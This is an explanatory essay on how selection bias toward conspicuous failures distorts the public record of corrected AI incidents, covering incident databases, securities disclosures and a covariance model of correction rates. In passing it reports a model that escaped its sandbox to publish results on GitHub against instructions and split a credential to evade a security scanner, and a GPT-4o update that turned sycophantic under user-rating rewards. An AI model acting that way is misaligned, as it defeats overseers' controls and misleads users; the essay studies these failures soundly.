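# Selection bias toward conspicuous failures in the record of corrected AI incidents

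## What the public record of AI failures contains

In discussions of AI safety, people often argue that developers probably catch and fix most failures of their AI systems because they have caught and fixed most of the known ones. A failure is a case in which a deployed or tested AI system causes harm or behaves in a way its developer or deployer would count as wrong. Selection bias toward conspicuous failures is a suspected flaw in this argument. Failures become known mostly when they are conspicuous, meaning vivid, publicly visible and easy to attribute to an AI system, and companies may also feel the most pressure to fix these failures.

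The argument matters most to developers who practise iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and correcting them using the failures seen in use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the general principle most plainly. It argues that AI advances through a continuous series of systems, that developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one, and that deployment therefore "aids rather than opposes safety". About two years after first giving outside developers access to its models in 2020, OpenAI had already reported that deployment taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. The latest version of the argument, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), gives the example of a model that works unattended for long periods. In limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's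 tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

According to the selection objection, such corrections do happen, but they don't justify conclusions about failures nobody wrote up. The objection depends on two claims. The first is that the chance of a failure entering the record, its inclusion probability, differs a great deal between kinds of failure. The second is that developers correct the recorded kinds more often than the unrecorded ones. People who run the databases make much the same point as the first claim. The second is a hypothesis and could well be false, since a company might fix its inconspicuous faults just as diligently without telling anyone.

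### Three databases and how entries get into them

The record is all public documentation of AI failures, including news reports, court files and developers' own disclosures. Three databases sort part of this material into incidents. An incident is a failure, or a group of failures, that a database lists as one item.

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID), modeled on aviation's accident files. It counted as an incident any case where an AI system caused or nearly caused real-world harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) now defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played an important part. The definition includes "alleged" because the database's human editors record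 what public sources claim and do not rule on every claim. A submission needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and a harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without that system. Recurring concerns and demonstrated weaknesses that lack such an event are filed separately as "issues".

Editors normally leave out of the record errors that never got beyond testing or a private draft, degraded performance, ordinary customer inconvenience, and aggregate claims that nobody can resolve into identifiable events. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event qualifies as a near harm, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not qualify, because the safeguard worked. The rules therefore exclude many failures that somebody caught early, along with many that nobody caught at all.

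According to the *Initial Collection Methodology* of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a research assistant began the collection by drawing search terms from links that two researchers had gathered and opening the promising results on the first three pages of Google. Now anyone can submit a report. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. The AIID says most contributors work passively, sending in articles they have read about incidents. A failure that produced no article, court filing or public post has little chance of reaching the editors this way.

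The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which sorts news reports automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, first from a summary and then from the articles themselves, and write the details of each entry. An AIM incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. The pipeline gathers coverage of an event for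 four days, so later articles may create a duplicate entry.

The third collection is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and grew into an open public-interest resource. McGregor placed it among several lists that individuals were keeping at the time; Charlie Pownall, whose background was in reputation management, kept this one. Its scope is wider than the AIID's because it also covers controversies, algorithms and automation.

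### Sizes, yearly counts and rates

Mengesha and colleagues count 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards in AIM as of spring 2026. AIM's total is larger partly because its method produces many more duplicates and many more general stories about a type of harm. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives a larger number for the AIID, but it counts source documents, and several documents often describe one incident. An undated beSpacific notice, *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, gives "1,000+" entries for the AIAAIC repository.

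The number of recorded incidents is growing. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives the AIID's totals as 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. AIM reached 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026.

None of these numbers is a failure rate, because the databases don't measure how much people used the systems. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people notice and report failures, how widely organisations deploy the systems, and how often the systems do harm per use. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which he says are getting safer per mile while their numbers on the road increase. A count of collisions could rise even as the cars became safer.

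The people who run the databases acknowledge this bias. The AI Incident Database tells readers to treat its contents as representative of "public incidents", because the collection grew out of incidents notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Atherton and McGregor add that the records likely overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and underrepresent marginalised groups, private organisations and harm that unfolds "as ordinary administration". The OECD concedes that AIM probably captures only a subset of incidents worldwide, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyses the entries as patterns of media coverage. These judgments deserve weight because they come from people who handle the material every day, but they don't measure the skew. Its size can't be determined from the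 databases alone, because that would require information about the failures they omit.

### Instances, patterns and entries

People arguing about the record often conflate three things that need to be counted separately. A failure instance is one occurrence of a fault, such as in a single conversation. A failure pattern is the recurring fault behind many instances. A database entry is whatever the editors chose to file under one number, which may be one instance, hundreds of instances, or a description of the pattern without any particular instance.

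Entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) vary in scope. One covers gender bias in Google Translate, a pattern that could affect any user on any day. Another covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, while other Tesla crashes have their own entries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem multiplicity: a single system can fail many people in nearly the same way, and even a small chance of error in a popular chatbot can affect thousands. The editors partly address it with the "variant", a separate incident involving the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm. Some cases are still hard to count. The AIID has a single entry for the Dutch authorities' wrongful accusations of benefit fraud against families, which were partly due to a discriminatory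 algorithm, but counting one incident per family would also be defensible. The choice affects percentages later calculated from the database.

A type of failure can be well known even when nearly all its instances go unreported. The clearest example is chatbots that respond badly to users who talk about suicide or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. They took OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 per cent of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to an estimate of weekly US users across all chatbots, which reached about 243 million by December 2025. This gave roughly 12 million relevant conversations for the year. They then applied rates of undesired responses derived from OpenAI's published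 test results, which were about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

Their search of the AIID for the same year found 12 matching entries. Six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

The estimate of 4 million is uncertain. It applies ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, and the response rates come from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, so they may well overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be 40,000 instances, compared with a dozen entries. Even with the composite entries counted at the top of the range that Mengesha and colleagues assign them, the 12 entries together represent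 about 110,000 instances, under 3 per cent of the estimate.

The case also shows that a yearly count of incidents can rise while the failure rate falls. Matching AIID entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over the same period, on the same rough estimates, the share of relevant conversations that went wrong fell from about 60 per cent to about a third.

The pattern still became public, because newspapers covered the deaths, families sued, and OpenAI published figures on its models' responses. A defender of iterative deployment can fairly reply that this is all the method requires, since a developer needs to see a fault only a few times, not four million times, to fix it. But the reply applies only to known faults, and the number of unrecorded instances of a known fault does not indicate how many other faults remain unknown.

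### What counts as a correction

A correction is a change that stops a failure pattern or reduces it to a stated level. An apology or public statement alone does not count. The AIID's editors track a broader category, the "incident response", which Atherton and McGregor define as any concrete action taken because of an incident. Their examples include investigations, fines, refunds and apologies. Their response type called "correction" includes updating a model, which might stop a failure pattern, but also replacing a faulty court filing or restoring a user's account, which repairs only one instance. Some entries have no faulty system to correct. For example, a voice-cloning tool used in a scam may have worked exactly as its developer intended. A researcher who wants a correction rate from the AIID therefore has to judge each entry individually.

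Three quantities should be kept distinct. The apparent correction rate is the share of recorded failures that developers or deployers corrected. The true correction rate is the same share of all failures, recorded or not. The unobserved share is the fraction of all failures, of a stated kind and in a stated period, that is missing from the record. Each requires a choice of unit, and the pattern of failure is usually the sensible choice because a correction acts on a pattern.

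Suppose AI systems showed 100 failure patterns in a year, ten reached the public record, and developers corrected eight of those ten. The apparent correction rate is 80 per cent. Judging from the record alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if developers corrected none of the other 90 patterns, to 98 per cent, if they corrected all of them without public notice.

A list of failures that developers caught and fixed has a correction rate of 100 per cent by construction, however accurate each item is, so the rate is meaningless. An incident database can also include faults that nobody fixed. One of the AIID's early entries describes a man whom police arrested after software translated his social media post, "good morning", as "attack them". McGregor noted in 2021 that no technical means then existed to prevent that sort of mistake.

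OpenAI's account of its long-running model is closer to the hand-picked list. The company chose the cases to illustrate what iterative deployment can do. In one, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results on a public GitHub page. In another, it split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI also describes three actions that its new safeguards missed, which a pure success story would have left out, though it judged all three minor. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, it reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions but gave no figure, so readers cannot tell how much of the fault remained. They also cannot learn how often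 OpenAI corrects its failures, because the account could not include any that its staff and monitors never noticed.

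## How a failure reaches the record or drops out

A failure must pass all six filters in what Mengesha and colleagues picture as a funnel before it enters an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure. A record of the failure must exist and survive, and that record must reach a person who reports it. A database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

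A failure that has passed the first four filters is normally already public, so it is part of the record. The last two determine whether it also appears in a count of database entries.

### Detection

People immediately notice a car crash or a threatening message from a chatbot. They have much more trouble noticing an answer that is somewhat worse than it should have been, even when thousands of them get such answers.

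Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a failure of this quieter kind. In August and September 2025, three faults in the software and servers that run the company's Claude models worsened the models' answers. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the servers shared their work, which unintentionally misdirected many more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished extending it to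 every platform in the middle of the month.

The other two faults began in late August. A wrong setting occasionally made the models put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or make obvious errors in code. Engineers reversed it on 2 September, after eight days. A change to the code that picks each next word exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The bug sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration. Engineers undid that change on 4 September for one model and on 12 September for another.

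Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The company says its evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but the first complaints looked like normal feedback. They also contradicted one another because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. The company opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

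Users did detect the faults and engineers did fix them, as a defender of iterative deployment can point out. But the complaints became hard to ignore in the same days that more faults appeared and an unrelated change made the oldest fault, the routing error, up to 20 times as common. If it had stayed at 0.8 per cent of requests, it might have lasted much longer. Engineers were fastest to remove the fault with the most visible symptom, the foreign characters. That fits the idea that conspicuous failures get quicker attention, but it's weak evidence because the investigation was starting just as this fault appeared.

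### Attribution

Even when people notice a harm, they may not connect it with an AI system. The connection is easy to make when a car has no driver or a chatbot's words are on the screen, but much harder when an institution makes a decision using software that people don't see.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2019. They found that an algorithm US health systems used to pick patients for extra care gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. A patient who was not offered extra care could not have detected this without knowing that the score existed and comparing their own score and health with those of many other people. The bias became known because researchers with access to the data could make that comparison.

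The case is a diffuse failure, whose harm is spread over many people or a long time, so that no single event reveals it. It is an exception because a research team with the right data seldom examines a diffuse failure. Mengesha and colleagues put incidents found by academic surveys and bias cases exposed by lawsuits in a middle group, with a moderate chance of inclusion. For the lowest group, they imagine a credit-scoring model that marks down residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No resident can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. The failure ends in this example, so failures that never reach the record do not necessarily continue.

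### Recording

A harm that someone has noticed and traced to an AI system can still leave no record that others can examine. Whether it does depends heavily on reporting rules, as with self-driving cars in the United States. The national road-safety regulator requires companies to report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash had one of several listed consequences, such as a deployed airbag, a towed vehicle, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, or an injury that put someone in hospital. From these reports, Mengesha and colleagues took 537 incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of which involved property damage rather than injury. The data are good compared with other data on AI failures, although two companies may report the same crash and first reports are often incomplete. The rule doesn't cover a car that swerves and frightens its passengers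 but hits nothing, and few other AI systems are subject to any such rule.

A log of a chatbot conversation usually exists, but engineers can't always use it. Anthropic restricts how and when its engineers may read users' conversations with Claude, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. In August 2025, these restrictions protected users' privacy but also kept engineers from reading the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. A bad answer that the user didn't report therefore stayed in storage among millions of other conversations, with nothing marking it as a failure.

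### Disclosure

A company may have little reason to publish a record of its own failure. Annual, quarterly and special reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offer a way to study this, because companies listed on US stock markets must use them to disclose anything a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed US companies, chiefly Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. They then searched the company's filings from the 12 months after each incident. Four incidents appeared as identifiable events, and three more could be traced only through a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation. The total of seven is 2.3 per cent of the 307 incidents, and it falls to five on the strictest view of the doubtful cases. For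 another 278 incidents, the filings contained general warnings about a similar technology or kind of harm, but only 84 of these warnings matched the incident in both respects.

Keyword searches might have missed some disclosures, so the two researchers read all the relevant filings in full for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents. They found no missed disclosures. The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to have affected their accounts or led to formal legal action. They included a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and one of about $478 million at Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors. Disclosure seems to have depended less on how severely an incident harmed other people, but with only seven cases the study had little chance of detecting an effect of severity.

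A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), nearly agrees with these findings on how rarely companies report the incidents themselves. It gathered incidents from all three of the large databases and matched 1,901 of them to company filings made before and after the event. Companies themselves reported 33 of these incidents, or 1.7 per cent, and in 23 further cases a company rewrote an existing warning to refer to the specific technology, product or harm involved. The study also concluded that companies disclosed about half of the incidents, but it counted an incident as disclosed if the company's filings mentioned the same type of risk, out of 24 types, even if they never referred to the event. The agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation, since both draw on the AIID and on the same few large companies.

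The larger study also compares kinds of harm. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures, in which a system made errors, broke down or came under attack, but in only 2 per cent of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the filings before and after the incident warned of that type of risk. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, and no filing mentioned that type of risk.

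Companies anticipated 1 per cent of social system harms in their filings. Shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year raised that share to 29 per cent, so the gap isn't simply due to companies that list many risks.

Neither study measures how likely a hidden failure is to become public, because every incident they examined had already reached a database, usually through the press. Filings are meant for investors, so a company the size of Alphabet can properly leave out a small incident. Chincholikar and Chawla also did not search press releases, company blogs or earnings calls. Still, companies that so rarely mention a failure in their filings after newspapers have covered it are unlikely to use those filings to reveal one that nobody outside the company has heard of.

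Engineering reports such as the Claude postmortem are a more promising channel, but companies choose what goes into them. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail and did so here because of the scope and complexity of the problems. The postmortem also mentions that in December 2024 engineers had found a related fault, in which the most likely word sometimes disappeared, and had deployed a workaround. It includes this fault because removing the workaround later helped expose the compiler bug. The company would have had no similar reason to write about a smaller fault that engineers had fixed permanently.

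### Capture

A published failure enters a database only if someone submits it. Few people do this work at the AIID, where the 123 named contributors have averaged 40 submissions each. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found the same concentration in a May 2024 copy of the database. Seven submitters, one of them the combined category "anonymous", accounted for 70 per cent of its 657 incidents. Daniel Atherton, a co-author of the database's editorial guide, had submitted 149. The most frequent sources were British and American news outlets, with *The Guardian* first.

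What these volunteers happen to read therefore affects what the database contains, although Mengesha and colleagues report that some of them also search actively, using keyword alerts, language models and machine translation. The OECD's automated monitor doesn't depend on volunteers in this way, but it relies on news articles, so it can't capture failures that journalists never covered.

Self-driving crashes give a rough idea of how many incidents the AI Incident Database (AIID) can miss even when a public file lists them. The regulator's file held 1,021 such crashes for 2025, while the AIID lists 362 incidents of every kind for that year, so most of the crashes almost certainly have no entry of their own. Some would not have qualified anyway, for example because another driver was at fault.

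Outsiders often cannot tell which filter stopped a failure. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, by Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, cites the sudden fall in Japanese and US share prices on 5 August 2024. It reports that the International Monetary Fund linked the fall to algorithmic trading, yet that the event is absent from the AI incident database. Perhaps nobody submitted it, or it may have failed at attribution or scope, because trading algorithms need not be AI.

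### Scope

The last filter is the database's own definition of an incident. The AIID covers specific events. The AIAAIC repository defines an incident more narrowly, as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public". This wording excludes gradual harms, which aren't sudden, and concealed harms, which haven't become public.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from these two databases and listed the single-event requirement among the limits of their data. They note that harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear. Their example is image generators trained on artists' work. Such a generator may produce a picture that infringes a particular artist's copyright, which is an event with a date, a victim and possibly a lawsuit. The same generators may also make human artists'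 work less valuable over a period of years, but this doesn't happen on a particular day, so an editor would have no event to enter. Other harms on their list, such as the loss of critical thinking, are also hard to record as single events.

Some cumulative harms do enter the record. The OECD's definition allows for a "series of events", and the AIID contains some entries about general patterns. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, 169 were social system harms, including the fall in traffic to the Turkish news sites. A cumulative harm can be recorded when a datable event represents it, but the database then shows that event rather than the extent of the harm.

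Scope rules also exclude failures that have passed every earlier filter. The three Claude faults affected a great many people, and the developer documented them in unusual detail. But they count as degraded performance, so a strict reading of the AIID's rules would exclude them.

### How the filters multiply

Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at different stages multiply together. They grade the probability of inclusion only as high, moderate or low, so the rates in the following example are invented. The example gives the share of conspicuous and diffuse failures that pass each filter, and the share still left afterwards.

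| Filter | Conspicuous: pass rate | Conspicuous: share left | Diffuse: pass rate | Diffuse: share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.90 | 90% | 0.30 | 30% |
| Attribution | 0.90 | 81% | 0.30 | 9% |
| Recording | 0.95 | 77% | 0.50 | 4.5% |
| Disclosure | 0.80 | 62% | 0.30 | 1.4% |
| Capture | 0.70 | 43% | 0.30 | 0.4% |
| Scope | 0.95 | 41% | 0.50 | 0.2% |

A conspicuous failure is at most three times as likely as a diffuse one to pass any single filter, but after all the filters it is about 200 times as likely to have an entry. Suppose that 1,000 conspicuous and 10,000 diffuse failures occurred in a year. The database would gain about 409 entries for conspicuous failures and 20 for diffuse ones. Conspicuous failures would make up 95 per cent of the entries but only 9 per cent of the failures.

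Improving one filter would still leave most diffuse failures out of the record. If better monitoring raised their detection rate from 30 to 90 per cent, their overall chance of inclusion would rise only from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

The arithmetic is only right if each rate refers to the failures that have passed all the earlier filters. Measuring each rate on all failures and then multiplying the results could badly overstate the loss, because the same feature often helps a failure through several filters. If an AI system contributes to a death, for instance, relatives, doctors and courts have reasons to notice it, look for its cause, write it down and make it public. At the extreme, every failure that passes the strictest filter also passes all the others, and the chance of inclusion equals the lowest single rate. With the numbers above, that would be 70 per cent for the conspicuous kind and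 30 per cent for the diffuse kind, a gap of little more than two to one. The 200-fold gap therefore illustrates how moderate differences can multiply, and estimating the real gap would require real rates.

The chance of reaching the record also depends on whether one is tracking single instances or the pattern they form. If each instance of a fault has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of inclusion, any single instance will probably be missed. But if the fault occurs 1,000 times, the probability that at least one instance is recorded is about 86 per cent. This supports the case for iterative deployment.

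The calculation works best for faults such as a chatbot's occasional shocking reply, where each additional user is another chance to notice the fault. It doesn't work for faults like the bias in the health-risk algorithm. No patient could see other patients' scores, so a thousand more patients would not have made the bias any easier to notice.

### News coverage and changes over time

Since the databases rely so heavily on articles, journalists' choices affect several of these filters, but there is little direct evidence on those choices. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, used software to group the AIID's reports by topic and tracked the groups over time. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then declined, and by 2019 attention had moved to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive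 policing software. Reports on generative AI rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

This was coursework by three business students, and nobody had peer-reviewed or replicated it. More basically, the AIID contains only the stories that journalists wrote. More reports about chatbots in 2023 could mean that editors had become interested in chatbots, or that far more people were using them and running into their faults. To separate the two, one would start from a list of failures compiled without the press, such as the regulator's crash reports, and check which of them received news coverage. The students also found fewer reports for 2022 and attributed this to the way the AIID collected data that year, so a change in the number of reports may reflect a change in data collection and not in how often AI fails.

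The chance that an incident enters the record therefore changes over time. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe two opposing pressures on the AIID. People report more incidents when AI attracts more public attention, but each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect that the second effect "heavily dominates", but they have not measured either one, and the lead author works for a company that insures AI risks. The students' analysis supports the idea that interest fades for robots, but not for self-driving cars, which formed a clear group of reports in every year they examined.

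A change in the share of failures that get recorded can look like a change in reliability. Trout and colleagues compared the number of AIID incidents involving generative AI and similar frontier systems with the amount that businesses spent on access to frontier models. Between 2023 and 2025 the incidents roughly doubled while the spending grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell to 8.7 per cent of their earlier level. The systems could have become much more reliable. But if the true number of failures per dollar had not changed, a failure's chance of entering the AIID must have dropped by more than 90 per cent. Both changes may have contributed, and spending is only a crude measure of use. After combining several such measures, Trout and colleagues lean towards growing reliability. Their suspicion about underreporting weakens that reading, because growing underreporting would produce part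 of the same decline.

By contrast, OpenAI's internal counts grew nearly as fast as use. From 2024 to 2025, a combined measure of its content-moderation actions, complaints received and child-safety reports grew 5.1-fold, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. These figures mostly concern misuse by customers, and they also rise when a company spends more on looking for it, so they can't serve as a failure rate. But they suggest that counts based on news stories can fall behind growing use while a company's internal counts do not.

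Companies have recently disclosed more AI risks in their securities filings, though in general terms. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of incidents whose risk type a company never mentioned fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. They link this to the attention that followed ChatGPT, since companies began to name many types of risk at about the same time. Disclosure of social system harms barely changed, with companies leaving 99 per cent of them unmentioned before 2024 and 96 per cent since.

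Mengesha and colleagues observe that articles about a single incident can appear months or even years after it, when first reports give way to analysis and stories about trends. Their software therefore ignores the latest three months when it compares recent periods. People may take much longer than that to recognise a slow failure, so the most recent years of the record are probably the least complete for diffuse failures.

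## How selection distorts the apparent correction rate

A record that misses nearly all diffuse failures can still give the right correction rate. If developers correct 90 per cent of conspicuous failures and 90 per cent of diffuse ones, they will have corrected about 90 per cent of the failures in the record, even if only one failure in a thousand is recorded. An opinion poll of a tiny fraction of voters can be accurate for the same reason, provided they vote like everyone else. The apparent rate is wrong when developers are more likely, or less likely, to correct the failures that reach the record than the ones that don't.

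### The covariance result

Suppose that failures come in kinds, and that each kind has its own inclusion probability, p, and its own probability of correction, c. Suppose also that within any one kind the two events are independent, so that reaching the record makes correction neither more nor less likely. If E stands for the average over all failures, a randomly chosen failure has a chance E[p] of being in the record. Its chance of being in the record and also having a correction is E[pc], the average of p times c. In a record large enough for luck to even out, dividing one by the other gives the apparent correction rate:

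apparent rate = E[pc] / E[p]

The true rate is E[c]. The difference between the two rates depends on the covariance of p and c, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or Cov(p, c) = E[pc] − E[p]E[c]. Dividing this by E[p] gives:

apparent rate − true rate = Cov(p, c) / E[p]

The covariance is positive if failures with a high p tend to have a high c, and negative if they tend to have a low c. If c is the same for every kind of failure, the covariance is zero, however much p varies. Missing failures alone therefore don't inflate the apparent rate. A smaller record isn't necessarily more biased either, because halving every inclusion probability would halve both the covariance and E[p], leaving the error unchanged.

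In a hypothetical year, there are 1,000 conspicuous failures and 9,000 diffuse ones. The record includes each conspicuous failure with probability 0.4 and each diffuse one with probability 0.002, about the same as in the earlier example of the six filters. Developers correct 90 per cent of the conspicuous failures but only 20 per cent of the diffuse ones. The record then contains 400 conspicuous failures, of which 360 were corrected, and 18 diffuse failures, of which about four were corrected, so the apparent correction rate is 87 per cent. Across all 10,000 failures, developers corrected 900 conspicuous and 1,800 diffuse ones, so the true rate is 27 per cent.

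With only two kinds of failure, the error in the apparent correction rate is the product of two differences. Conspicuous failures make up 96 per cent of this record but 10 per cent of all failures, a difference of 86 points. Developers correct them at a rate 70 points higher than diffuse failures. The record therefore overstates the true correction rate by 0.86 × 0.70, or about 60 points.

The result reverses if insiders silently fix most of the diffuse failures. The following table varies only the share of diffuse failures that developers correct.

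| Diffuse failures corrected | Apparent rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.1% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 87.0% | 27.0% |
| 50% | 88.3% | 54.0% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 90.2% | 94.5% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 99.0% |

If developers correct 95 per cent of diffuse failures, the record understates the true correction rate by about four points. But the apparent rate barely changes as the true rate goes from 9 to 99 per cent, so someone who saw only the record could hardly tell a low true rate from a high one. Because developers correct 90 per cent of the conspicuous failures, the record can overstate the true rate by as much as 77 points but understate it by no more than nine.

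The assumption of independence within a kind may well be wrong, because publicity can itself lead to a correction. Suppose developers still correct 900 of the 1,000 conspicuous failures, including 392 of the 400 in the record but only 508 of the 600 outside it. The true rate remains 27 per cent, but the apparent rate rises from 87 to about 95 per cent.

### Why developers might correct recorded failures more often

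Developers can't deliberately correct a failure they haven't noticed, and whatever alerts the public to a failure often alerts developers too. An obvious fault is also easier to diagnose, because it usually has a starting date and a symptom engineers can reproduce. Among the three Claude faults, for instance, engineers fixed the foreign characters faster than the less visible routing error.

Publicity may add pressure, although the evidence is mixed. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, compared how companies responded to incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist and antisemitic messages within a day of its release, the company published a blog post promising to learn from the experience. When another Microsoft incident harmed an organisation, the company opened an inquiry within a month. Richards and colleagues suspect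 that exposure alone often fails to make a powerful company respond substantively, and that regulators and institutional victims have more leverage than ordinary users. They call the evidence on victims tentative. They also studied only public responses, so a company that said little may still have changed its system.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI corrected a conspicuous failure within days. An update had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff saw that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system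 prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The failure was easy to see and share. CNN (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the update after users posted screenshots and anecdotes of the chatbot praising them excessively. Users could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier, and engineers had a working version to restore.

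OpenAI's own tests before release had missed the sycophancy, which none of them measured. The company trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, and for this update it had added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' positive ratings. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

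Later measurements showed that milder sycophancy was widespread. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models requests for advice and descriptions of what people had done. On average, the models affirmed the users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every writer in this set to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

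Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) specify in a preprint of the same title that they tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before the faulty update. The averages cover all 11 models, so they don't measure how sycophantic that version was. But the researchers took the sycophantic answers for one experiment from that version, using four posts in which it had cleared a writer whom the forum had blamed. OpenAI may have restored a different version in April, but GPT-4o plainly had some of the fault before the update made the fault widely known.

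Their experiments also suggest why users might not report the milder form. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified and another to treat them as unacceptable. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Both groups mentioned the chatbot's objectivity about equally often. Because the comparison was with a disapproving chatbot, the experiment may exaggerate the effects of agreeable answers relative to balanced ones. Still, users are unlikely to complain much about a fault they mistake for good advice, and a developer who trains on user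 ratings may even reinforce it.

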